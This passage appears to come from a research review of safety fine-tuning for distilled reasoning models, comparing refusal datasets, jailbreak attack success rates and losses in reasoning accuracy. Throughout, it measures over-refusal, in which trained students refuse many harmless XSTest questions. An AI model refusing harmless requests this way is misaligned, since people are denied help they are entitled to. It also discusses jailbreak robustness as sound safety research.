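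*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three kinds of answer-only safety response for Llama-3.1-8B: a plain statement of refusal, an explanation of the harm, or both. After training on 1,024 examples of any of these, the model complied with at most 3% of harmful requests. But it complied with 71% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on explanations alone, and only 24% after training on refusal statements alone. Students with similarly low ASRs can therefore have learned very different behavior, and a fixed apology seems especially likely to teach a student to refuse too broadly.

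#### Students that recovered without reasoning

Qwen3-14B is the clearest exception to the missing-coverage prediction. Training on empty-trace refusals lowered its ASR from 60.0% to 1.3%, its lowest result. Training instead on ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces, which do contain reasoning that leads to a safe response, lowered it only to 58.0%.

Qwen3-14B differs from the R1-Distill students in two ways. First, it had kept its ordinary refusals. The untreated model gave unsafe answers to only 4% of plain questions and failed mainly under PAP (84%) and PAIR (92%). Second, Qwen3 models can answer with or without a trace. *Beyond SFT* tested Qwen3-8B in both modes on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and found it safer without reasoning. In the deception category, for example, it scored 0.90 without a trace and 0.71 with one, on a scale where 1 is safest. Empty-trace refusals may have taught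 Qwen3-14B to switch to its safer mode when a request looks suspicious, and R1-Distill students don't have such a mode.

Smaller Qwen3 models show a similar pattern. *ThinkSafe* compares several safety datasets, including DirectRefusal, whose short fixed trace contains no real reasoning about the request. DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-0.6B's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 66.5% to 11.8%, while STAR-1 lowered it only to 38.0%. Much of DirectRefusal's effect may come from indiscriminate refusal, because the student then refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. Qwen3-1.7B's harmful-response rate fell to 5.8% with DirectRefusal and 7.7% with STAR-1, and DirectRefusal again made the student refuse most harmless questions.

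Exceptions also occur outside Qwen3. Ten DirectRefusal examples restored most of s1.1-7B's refusals in Xie and colleagues' tests, but its responses then kept repeating the wording of the training data. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that another reasoning model, Deepthought-8B, refused a harmful request after training on direct refusals, but the evidence is a single printed example that shows only the final output.

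For two of the R1-Distill students, empty-trace refusals also worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces. The Llama student's ASR was 34.7% with empty traces and 36.0% with ordinary ones, and the 32B student's was 26.7% and 31.3%. So a reasoning trace doesn't help much unless it leads firmly to a refusal.

### Higher-scored and hand-picked examples

To test whether STAR-1's strict selection matters, Wang and colleagues took another 1,000 examples from the same pool, with an average score of 7.7 instead of a full 10. The 1.5B student reached an average safety rate of 76.0% with the medium-scored examples and 90.3% with STAR-1. The 7B student reached 83.9% and 93.3%.

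The medium-scored examples still produced 74% of the gain in the smaller student and 80% in the larger one. For the 7B student, the difference was largest on jailbreaks. Its safety rate on WildJailbreak was 74.0% with medium-scored examples and 87.6% with STAR-1, while on StrongREJECT it was 93.3% and 99.0%. Medium-scored examples may be enough to teach a student to refuse plain requests, and higher-scored ones may matter most when the request is disguised.

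The comparison can't show which part of the score matters. Examples with lower scores may contain unsafe text, cite the wrong rules or reason badly, and each flaw could harm the student model's training differently.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* selects examples based on the student instead of the response. A small classifier uses the student's internal activity to estimate how likely the student is to refuse at each point in its trace. The researchers then pick the requests on which that estimate drops furthest between the body of the trace and its end, reasoning that these examples target the failure directly.

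They selected 700 examples from a set of 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples. The table compares the ASRs after training on these 700 with those after training on the full set and on examples selected in two other ways.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
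| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | about 21,600 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard | about 5,600 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drop in predicted refusal | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper gives the share of examples it used as the top 1.3% in its introduction and 1.7% in its abstract. The second figure fits the reported results, since 700 of 40,000 is 1.75%. The introduction also claims an ASR below 5%, but three of the four reported scores are 5% or 6%.

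The paper calls the 700 examples comparable to the full set. They produced 92% to 93% of the full set's improvement on JailbreakBench, but on WildJailbreak only 76% for the 8B student and 86% for the 7B student. These results are impressive for so little data, but they don't show that the selection method works, because the paper reports no run with 700 random examples. Random samples can also come close to much larger datasets, as Wang and colleagues' sample of 1,000 SafeChain items did.

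The training settings also favoured a small dataset. With batches of four, 700 examples give 175 gradient steps, more than four times as many as Wang and colleagues used for five passes through STAR-1. Training on a random set of the same size with the same settings would show how much the selection adds. If the selected examples worked much better, that would be good evidence for suppression, because the method picks requests that the student seems about to refuse but then doesn't.

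### Safety data that lowers safety

Fine-tuning on safe responses can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three chat models to resist jailbreaks in many languages. They collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and trained the models to copy them, without reasoning traces. They then tested the models on 3,150 harmful prompts from MultiJail, a separate dataset that includes some languages not in the training data.

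The teacher gave unsafe responses to only 3.1% of the test prompts, yet every student became less safe after training on its responses. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's "boundary" responses were the cause. These are safe but engage with a sensitive subject instead of declining, for example by discussing controversial history carefully or trying to handle an unsafe role-play without causing harm. Another model classed 33.1% of the responses as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. The researchers then retrained the students on simple refusals only.

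| Student | ASR before training | All responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

In repeated runs, the increases were statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen3 but not for Llama. Updating all of Gemma's parameters instead of a small added set gave a similar result (19.8%), so the training method doesn't explain the damage.

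Boundary responses resemble weak vacillation. In both cases, a capable teacher engages with part of a risky request and stays safe, but a student that copies it becomes easier to exploit. The two experiments used different teachers, students and formats, which makes the shared pattern more convincing. But the multilingual study is weaker evidence because its set of simple refusals was also smaller, at about 16,000 examples. Removing the same number of responses at random would have shown whether the boundary responses were the cause.

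They can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, which was still more than twice as unsafe after copying only simple refusals as before. Its original safety training apparently worked better than the behaviour it copied from o1-mini. This is consistent with forgetting, in which the new safety examples overwrite part of the old training. Gemma had not gone through reasoning distillation, so its result shows that such a loss is possible but not that it happened to s1.1-7B or the R1-Distill models.

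SafeChain can have the same effect on reasoning models. *Beyond SFT* trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three safety datasets and scored their answers on AttaQ.

| Training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

These datasets differ in size, and the researchers trained for five epochs on STAR-1 but only one on the others, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of example quality. It does show that the same data can leave one student unchanged and make another much less safe.

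How safe the student was before training probably explains part of this. *ThinkSafe* reports that SafeChain raised Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 41.2%, so its safety rate fell from about 92% to 59%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the full SafeChain dataset raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's safety rate on the same benchmark from 36% to 65%. The data may make students behave more like the model that wrote it, which would help students that start out less safe than that model and harm those that start out safer. That can't fully explain the results, because Qwen3-0.6B's safety rate started at only 34% and still fell to 27%.

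*ThinkSafe* also compares different responses to the same prompts. Its method keeps SafeChain's prompts but replaces the responses with ones the student wrote itself after being instructed to refuse the harmful requests. Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT started at 36.1%. It rose to 57.5% after training on SafeChain's responses, but fell to 9.6% after training on the model's own responses. Since the prompts were the same, SafeChain's responses must have caused the higher rate.

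### How far the pattern supports missing coverage

Missing coverage can be strong or weak. In the strong form, the student can't end a reasoning trace with a refusal because it was never trained on a trace that ends that way. In the weak form, it can refuse but rarely does, because nearly every trace it was trained on led to an answer.

The self-written examples count heavily against the strong form. *ThinkSafe* needs no teacher because the student, even before safety training, writes safe reasoning and refusals when told that a request is harmful. *Beyond SFT* supports the same conclusion with reinforcement learning. It trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on STAR-1's requests without showing it any responses, and rewarded good answers among those the model wrote itself. The trained model refused 66% of the risky requests in AIR-Bench, a test based on government regulations and company policies, compared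 with 26% before training and 59% after fine-tuning on STAR-1's written responses. Rewards can reinforce only behaviour that the student sometimes produces, so it must already have been able to refuse some of the requests.

The weak form fits most of the results. It explains why STAR-1's reasoning helped the distilled students in Wang and colleagues' study but not the chat models, and why the Tsinghua group's 7B student refused only when it left its trace empty. It is also consistent with the poor results of DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces, if coverage means a clear path to refusal and not just a safe ending. But the weak form of missing coverage is hard to tell apart from suppression. Under both explanations, the student can refuse but usually doesn't, and missing coverage adds only that the reasoning the student copied is the cause.

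The recovery of students trained on answer-only refusals doesn't settle whether missing coverage causes the loss of safety. If they recovered by skipping their reasoning traces, they never learned to refuse after reasoning, and a jailbreak that got them to start a trace might still work. If they wrote full traces and then refused, they learned something that none of their examples showed, and the case for missing coverage would be much weaker.

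Researchers could test this by training a student on answer-only refusals, then starting each of its responses to harmful requests with the first sentence of an ordinary trace, so that it could no longer skip the reasoning. If missing coverage is the explanation, most of the regained refusals should disappear. A student trained on short traces should keep most of its refusals under the same treatment. That result would rule out the possibility that the added sentence is itself a jailbreak.

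## The cost in reasoning accuracy and needless refusals

Safety training can reduce a reasoning model's accuracy and make it refuse harmless requests. Estimates of the lost accuracy range from nothing to almost 40 percentage points, and they differ even when the safety examples are the same. Fewer groups have measured over-refusal, but after training on very small amounts of safety data, it can be severe enough to cast doubt on whether the model has regained its safety.

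### Experiments with little or no loss of accuracy

Yong and Bach found no loss of accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, or on the science test GPQA with any of the four amounts of safety data they tested. They show these accuracies only in a chart, without values.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy stayed stable after training on 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The Tsinghua researchers tested the model on mathematics and programming, where it averaged 58.4% before safety training. After training on 1,000 examples, it averaged between 57.4% and 59.7%, depending on the kind of response in the examples.

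Not all of their other students did as well. R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 47.2% to between 41.9% and 46.3%, depending on the safety set, and the strict safety prompt, one of the best sets for safety, lowered its accuracy the most. Refusals with empty traces lowered the accuracy of the two largest students far more. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B dropped from 73.5% to 54.4% and Qwen3-14B from 80.0% to 66.8%. The 32B student lost 40 points on MATH-500 but none in programming, while Qwen3-14B lost 38 points in programming and almost none in mathematics. One possible reason for this difference is that each student had learned to skip its reasoning on some kinds of problem.

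*ThinkSafe* reports a similar effect. Removing the traces from the refusals in its training data, but not from the harmless examples, lowered the Llama student's accuracy from 67.6% to 64.1%. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the student's reasoning, though they didn't test this directly.

Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell slightly with STAR-1, by an average of 1.1 points across five tests and five students. The 7B student lost the most, 3.0 points, and the 32B student gained 1.3.

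### Two questions out of thirty

Changes this small depend heavily on a few answers. One of the five tests is AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The 7B student solved 12 of them (40.0%), down from 14 (46.7%). Because each test counts equally in the average, those two problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.0-point drop.

The drop in the overall average also comes largely from a few AIME answers. After STAR-1 training, the five students together gave five fewer correct answers out of 150, which accounts for about 0.7 points of the 1.1-point drop. Their average scores on the larger tests hardly changed, rising 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, and falling 0.2 on MATH-500. The 32B student's gain is no more reliable, since it comes mainly from 12 more correct answers on a 164-task programming test and 10 more on GPQA.

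Sampling several responses to each problem reduces this noise. *ThinkSafe* averages over eight and reports that training on STAR-1 lowered reasoning accuracy by 1.0 point for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 3.2 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The training method differed from Wang and colleagues', so this isn't an exact repeat, but the results also suggest a small loss that varies between students.

Absolute scores are even less comparable between papers. The untreated Llama student scores 63.8% on MATH-500 in the Tsinghua group's tests, 81.0% in Wang and colleagues' and 87.4% in *ThinkSafe*. That spread is several times larger than most of the accuracy losses.

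### Experiments with large losses

Huang and colleagues, who coined the term "safety tax", found that safety training lowered the accuracy of distilled 32B models. Xie and colleagues found much larger losses in s1.1-7B. The average in this table also includes GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Safety data | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 81.4% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
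| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 54.3% | 31.3% | 11.0% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 20.0% | 24.7% | 4.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 10.2% | 25.8% | 11.5% |

Losses of 17 to 39 points are too large to be noise. DirectRefusal also lowered the average accuracy of a larger student, s1.1-32B, from 68.4% to 47.0% on a slightly different set of tests.

Accuracy fell further when Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on more DirectRefusal examples, from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. These figures are probably for MATH-500, where the model scores 81.4% before this training and 10.2% after training on all 1,000 examples. If so, even 100 examples lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Xie and colleagues don't report accuracy for the models they trained on only ten examples.

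Some of this loss may come from missing answers rather than weaker reasoning. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing scores a little over 10%. The R1-ACT student scored 4.3%, which suggests that it often gave no valid answer. R1-ACT's harmful examples have empty answers, so the student may have learned to leave its own answers blank.

The students may also have refused some of the mathematics problems. Xie and colleagues compared the wording of treated and untreated students' responses to MATH-500 and found little overlap, which they attribute to treated students repeating safety phrases from the training data. A student that answers a mathematics problem with such phrases is over-refusing, but the test counts this as a wrong answer.

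### Learning rate, mixing and token limits

Training on STAR-1 lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 3.0 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment and s1.1-7B's by 17.1 points in Xie and colleagues'. Both groups started with a model that had already been through reasoning distillation, trained it for five epochs on the same 1,000 examples, and updated every parameter.

The most likely reason for the difference is the learning rate. Xie and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times Wang and colleagues' rate and ten times the rate the Tsinghua group settled on. The Tsinghua group found that 5 × 10⁻⁵ was high enough to damage R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning.

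In a second comparison, *ThinkSafe* applies DirectRefusal to seven students using LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters. The dataset that lowered s1.1-7B's accuracy by 39 points lowered these students' accuracy by at most 4.7, and one student gained 1.9. But training with LoRA also improved safety less. The two students that lost more than four points of accuracy had the largest drops in harmful responses on StrongREJECT, 53 and 55 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill student lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but became no safer on that test.

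The choice of student probably matters too, since s1.1-7B's much shorter reasoning training may be easier to overwrite.

Mixing safety examples into the distillation data should also protect reasoning, and Yong and Bach's results are consistent with this. But they used a lower learning rate than Xie and colleagues and at most 500 safety examples, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the protection comes from mixing. Reasoning data may not be essential for this protection. The Tsinghua group added no mathematics to its 1,000 safety examples, and accuracy stayed close to the original level even without the 100 harmless questions.

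Token limits are a weaker explanation. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, Yong and Bach allowed 8,000 for the trace alone, and the Tsinghua group allowed about 30,000 in total. Under a tight limit, a solution that is cut off counts as wrong. This may be why s1.1-7B scores only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro in Xie and colleagues' tests, half of what the original Qwen model scores. But the student without safety training faced the same limit and still solved 81.4% of MATH-500. The limit could explain the later collapse only if safety training made the student's solutions much longer or stopped it from finishing them, and Xie and colleagues don't report response lengths.

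### Safety examples in the student's own words

Xie and colleagues think the student's reasoning suffers because of distribution shift, as safety examples in other models' styles pull it away from its usual way of writing.

To test this, they had s1.1-7B rewrite each trace and answer in its own words before training on them. They kept the original text when a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task. The last column gives the share of the original loss that rewriting avoided. For DirectRefusal, this is (48.7 − 18.5) / (57.8 − 18.5).

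| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

Rewriting barely affected safety. The average safety rate fell by 3.2 points with DirectRefusal and by 0.3 or less with the other two. Reasoning accuracy improved, but none of the three students got back to the untreated student's 57.8%.

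Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples while keeping the total at 600. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% when all were rewritten. This experiment is better evidence than the dose experiment because the number of examples stays the same.

#### Two scores for 600 unrewritten examples

The 29.0% is puzzling because the dose experiment gave 16.4% for what looks like the same treatment, 600 unrewritten DirectRefusal examples. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference. If both figures are for MATH-500, sampling error on 500 problems could account for a gap of about 5 points but not 12.6. The two runs may have used different random subsets of the data, training may vary a lot from run to run, or the two charts may show different tests.

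If the difference does come from training, a single run could easily be off by ten points or more. An error of that size would be too small to explain the 37-point gain from rewriting 600 examples or the 40-point fall in the dose experiment, but large enough to explain STAR-1's gain of 3.4 points.

#### Style or repetition

Rewriting changes the variety and content of the traces as well as their style. Every original DirectRefusal trace is the same sentence, so the student sees it 1,000 times per epoch. The rewritten traces vary, and in the example that Xie and colleagues print, the rewritten answer also adds several legal alternatives. The improvement could come from breaking up the repetition, which would explain why rewriting helped least with STAR-1, whose traces were already varied. Having another model paraphrase DirectRefusal would separate the effect of variety from that of style,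 since it would add variety without moving the text closer to the student's own style.

Xie and colleagues also support their account with a correlation. The less a treated student's responses to MATH-500 resemble the untreated student's, the lower its accuracy. Part of this correlation is to be expected whatever caused the responses to change, because a student that answers mathematics problems with safety phrases will get them wrong and will also differ from the untreated student.

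STAR-1 gives another reason to doubt that style explains all of the lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the STAR-1 traces and the reasoning data for s1.1-7B and the R1-Distill students, so the style should be about equally familiar to all of them, yet s1.1-7B lost far more accuracy. Style may help explain why DirectRefusal reduced accuracy more than STAR-1 did in the same student. The learning rate and the choice of student better explain why STAR-1 reduced accuracy so much in one experiment and so little in the other.

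#### The mathematics of self-written examples

*ThinkSafe* takes the idea further by having the student write its own safety examples. It also gives the argument a mathematical form. Let *p* be the student's probability distribution over responses to a request, and let α be the probability that a safety filter accepts a response drawn from *p*. Keeping only the accepted responses gives a new distribution *p*⁺, where *p*⁺(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / α for each accepted response *y*. Then for any distribution *r* of safe training responses:

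KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. The equation follows from writing *p* as α*p*⁺ for accepted responses. The term −log α comes from requiring responses to be safe, and it is the same for any set of safe responses. The remaining term comes from using text from a source other than the student, and it is zero if the training responses follow the student's own distribution of safe responses.

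Making a student's responses safe adds little distance by this measure. If a student gives a safe response to a request only once in 100 attempts, −log α is about 4.6 for the whole response. A difference in style adds distance at every token, so over a few hundred tokens it can add far more.

*ThinkSafe*'s method doesn't remove the extra distance entirely, because the student writes its refusals after an instruction to refuse, which changes their wording. The researchers also acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee that reasoning will be preserved. In their results for Qwen3-1.7B, training on less familiar text did no measurable harm to accuracy. STAR-1's perplexity, which is higher the less well a model predicts a text, was 7.35 for this student, compared with 1.55 for the student's own responses. But accuracy was 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on its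 own responses, compared with 64.9% for the untreated student.

In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote safety data by the same method, and each was then trained on the other's data. Both reasoned worse afterwards, and Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 22.6 points. A fall of that size from 64.9% would leave it at about 42%, well below the 53.8% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which wrote its training data. Copying a weaker reasoner can't easily account for that, so a mismatch between the two models probably contributed.

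### Over-refusal after ten examples

In Xie and colleagues' tests, the untreated s1.1-7B accepted every harmless XSTest question. After ten STAR-1 examples, it accepted 30.2%.

The safety rate alone doesn't penalise needless refusals. A simple measure of selectivity is the percentage of harmful requests handled safely minus the percentage of harmless questions refused. This is S − (100 − A), where S is the safety rate on StrongREJECT and A is the percentage of XSTest questions accepted. Selectivity is 100 for a student with perfect judgement and 0 for one that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random.

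| Safety data | Safety rate, StrongREJECT | XSTest questions accepted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 100.0% | 38.0 |
| DirectRefusal, 10 examples | 87.9% | 51.8% | 39.7 |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 99.7% | 49.8% | 49.5 |
| STAR-1, 10 | 98.1% | 30.2% | 28.3 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 99.7% | 49.2% | 48.9 |
| R1-ACT, 10 | 75.4% | 43.8% | 19.2 |
| R1-ACT, 959 | 98.1% | 81.2% | 79.3 |

Ten STAR-1 examples did almost as well as 1,000 on safety rate. But two of the three students trained on ten examples scored worse on selectivity than the untreated student, and the third scored about the same. Each full dataset did better on selectivity than ten examples from it.

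The measure is harsh, because XSTest's harmless questions are chosen to sound dangerous, while StrongREJECT's requests are openly harmful. A student that refuses 70% of those harmless questions may still answer nearly all everyday ones. But a model can do well on both kinds of request. The untreated Qwen3-14B gave safe answers to 96% of the Tsinghua group's plain harmful questions and refused only 2.7% of XSTest's harmless ones.

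A student that refuses half of these questions has started refusing again without regaining the judgement that makes refusals useful. This weakens the case for suppression, because if ten examples had simply released the original model's behaviour, its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart should have returned too. Xie and colleagues don't give the original Qwen model's XSTest score, so we can't calculate how much of that ability the students regained.

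Yong and Bach's 50-example student might have over-refused less, because its reasoning data contained 1,000 harmless problems, but they don't report a test of over-refusal. Of the two smallest amounts of safety data that worked, the 50 mixed examples have a known effect only on accuracy, and the ten added later only on over-refusal.

### Adding harmless examples

R1-ACT stands out in the table because its full dataset includes 100 harmless requests with helpful answers, while the ten-example sample includes only harmful requests. Xie and colleagues conclude that the small sample taught the student to connect R1-ACT's fixed wording with refusal, while the full set taught it to assess the request first.

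The Tsinghua group tested the effect of harmless examples by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without its 100 XSTest questions. Without them, the average ASR was between 1.3% and 2.0%, but the student refused up to 54.7% of harmless questions. With them, the ASR rose to between 4.0% and 7.3%, a few more successful attacks out of 150, while over-refusal fell to between 6.7% and 12.0%.

The true benefit may be smaller, since the training questions and the 150 test questions both came from XSTest. The two sets contain different questions, but they follow the same patterns. This also complicates the comparison with other models. The group's student, the only one of the three trained on XSTest questions, refused 6.7% of the test questions, while the 7B student that Wang and colleagues had trained on STAR-1 refused 34.0% and RealSafe-R1-7B refused 36.0%.

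Wang and colleagues made harmless examples by having GPT-4o turn STAR-1's harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer these requests, kept the 915 best examples, and added 100, 500 or all 915 to STAR-1. Averaged over two students, the additions raised XSTest acceptance from 68.9% to 78.1% and lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Reasoning accuracy rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%. Harmless examples with full reasoning traces may reduce both needless refusals and the loss of reasoning accuracy, although the 0.9-point accuracy gain could be noise.

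#### The wording of the refusal

Over-refusal also depends on how the refusals in the safety examples are written. *Refuse without Refusal* starts from models without chat training and fine-tunes them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and, in its main experiments, 256 safety examples. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on stock refusal statements, 71% after training on explanations of the harm without a stock refusal, and 39% after training with both.

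Moving the refusal statement from the start of the response to the end raised acceptance from 39% to 60%. Explanations that named the requested action led to 80% acceptance, compared with 66% for generic ones. In all these cases, the model still complied with at most 6% of harmful requests. The researchers think stock phrases teach a model to react to alarming words instead of to what the user wants.

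With 1,024 safety examples, training on refusal statements alone halved the acceptance of harmless questions compared with the smaller dose, while training on explanations left it unchanged. By contrast, in Xie and colleagues' tests, s1.1-7B accepted more harmless questions after training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples than after ten. STAR-1's traces discuss the particular request and the rule that applies to it, so more examples may teach a student where the limits are, while more copies of a stock refusal only strengthen the habit of refusing.

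The wording had little effect on general ability. The three Llama models averaged between 53.3% and 54.1% across six tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model can therefore have a severe problem with either over-refusal or lost accuracy without having the other.

### Evidence for and against a real conflict

Several results show that restoring safety need not reduce accuracy, as it should if safety and reasoning competed for the same parts of the network. Yong and Bach's mixed training left accuracy intact at every dose of safety data. In *ThinkSafe*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2% after training on its own responses, while its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. It refused only 2.8% of harmless XSTest questions. Qwen3-4B was fairly safe before this training, however, so it had less safety to regain than a typical distilled student.

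One of Xie and colleagues' QLoRA runs on s1.1-7B, which used rewritten DirectRefusal examples, is a closer test. The average safety rate rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and average accuracy went from 57.8% to 59.2%. The strong version of the conflict explanation rules out this result. But this was a single run, the matching run with unrewritten examples may have had a technical fault, and Xie and colleagues don't report how many harmless questions this student refused.

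The Llama student in *ThinkSafe* fits the conflict explanation better.

| Training data for R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 54.0% | 0.4% |
| Its own responses | 67.6% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| SafeChain | 64.1% | 46.3% | 1.6% |
| STAR-1 | 64.5% | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 62.9% | 0.6% | 50.0% |

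Training the student on its own responses preserved its accuracy but left it giving harmful responses to about a quarter of the requests. The two datasets that made it much safer lowered its accuracy by 3.2 and 4.7 points and made it refuse more harmless requests. With SafeChain, accuracy fell without much gain in safety, so the pattern isn't a strict trade-off. This student may still be unable to become much safer without losing accuracy, or the self-written examples may have been too weak. Training it on more of its own refusals until its harmful responses fell to STAR-1's 3.5% would help decide between these explanations. If accuracy stayed near 67% and the student still answered harmless questions, the losses with STAR-1 and DirectRefusal would have come from the training data rather than from making the student safer.

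## Comparison with students that had no safety training

If ten safety examples restore a student's refusals because the student kept its old safety training, a similar model without that training should need many more. A 2023 study of models with no prior safety training gives some idea of how many. So does the work on the R1-Distill models, most of which DeepSeek built from models that also had none.

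### Teaching refusal to base models

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models, and a Falcon model on 20,000 items from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers written by another language model. All three were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow or refuse instructions. The researchers read the fine-tuned 7B LLaMA's responses to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe.

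For safety data, the researchers took 2,000 hostile questions that people had written to test a chatbot. GPT-3.5 turned these into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 100 to 2,000 of these examples mixed in. A scoring model rated the harmfulness of each response from the fine-tuned models.

| Safety examples | Share of mixture | Reported effect |
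|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | Harmfulness begins to fall |
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.4% to 4.8% | Harmfulness is substantially lower |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | Over half of 50 harmless XSTest questions get an overcautious response |

The three models behaved similarly. General ability hardly changed. On a test of yes/no questions, the 7B LLaMA model scored 77.2% when trained without safety data and 77.1% when trained with 2,000 safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the over-refusal arose because the training data had too few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

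The LLaMA model had no earlier refusal training, yet it learned to refuse from a few hundred safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones. *Refuse without Refusal* reports a similar result for the newer base model Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to refuse from 256 safety examples. A student that recovers after a few hundred examples therefore need not have kept any safety, so recovery alone does not prove later claims that a few examples "activate" existing safety.

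Base models may learn this quickly because they already know a lot about harm. Without safety data, the LLaMA model tended to answer safely when Bianchi and colleagues asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it complied when they told it to argue for the claim. The model could already express disapproval, so the safety examples may only have had to teach it to decline the task as well.

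#### Whether 50 examples is fewer than 1,000

s1.1-7B and LLaMA needed the same share of safety data, 4.8% of the training mixture. Yong and Bach used 50 safety examples out of 1,050 for s1.1-7B, while LLaMA needed 1,000 out of 21,000. Comparing only the number of safety examples would suggest that s1.1-7B's earlier safety training gave it an advantage, because it needed a twentieth as many, but the equal shares don't show one.

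Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA to train a very small set of added parameters, while Yong and Bach followed the s1 recipe, which updates the whole model. They also used different tests and measures of harm, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the earlier safety training helped.

Bianchi and colleagues also trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I...?") and others on the same requests worded as instructions ("Write a guide to..."). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the others did, so their new refusals depended partly on wording. This suggests a better way to look for retained safety, which is to test students on wordings absent from their safety data. A student that had kept a broad ability to refuse should need less help to apply it to a new wording.

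### Where the R1-Distill models started

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), only one of the six R1-Distill models started as a safety-trained chat model. Several papers nonetheless describe these models as safety-trained chat models that distillation made less safe.

| Student | Starting model | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics base model |
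| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat model |

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, has the same list and adds that DeepSeek gave these students only supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. A copy of DeepSeek's model card on AlphaNeural confirms that the 8B student started from "Llama3.1-8B-Base". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the same origins for the 7B and 8B students and notes that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for them.

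The students could still have learned some refusals from the distillation data. About 75% of its 804,745 samples are mathematics and code, but 177,812 are general samples such as writing, factual questions and role-play. DeepSeek took some of these from the fine-tuning data for its chat model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek lists no safety category, but if one general sample in a thousand were a refusal, the students would have seen about 178 refusals.

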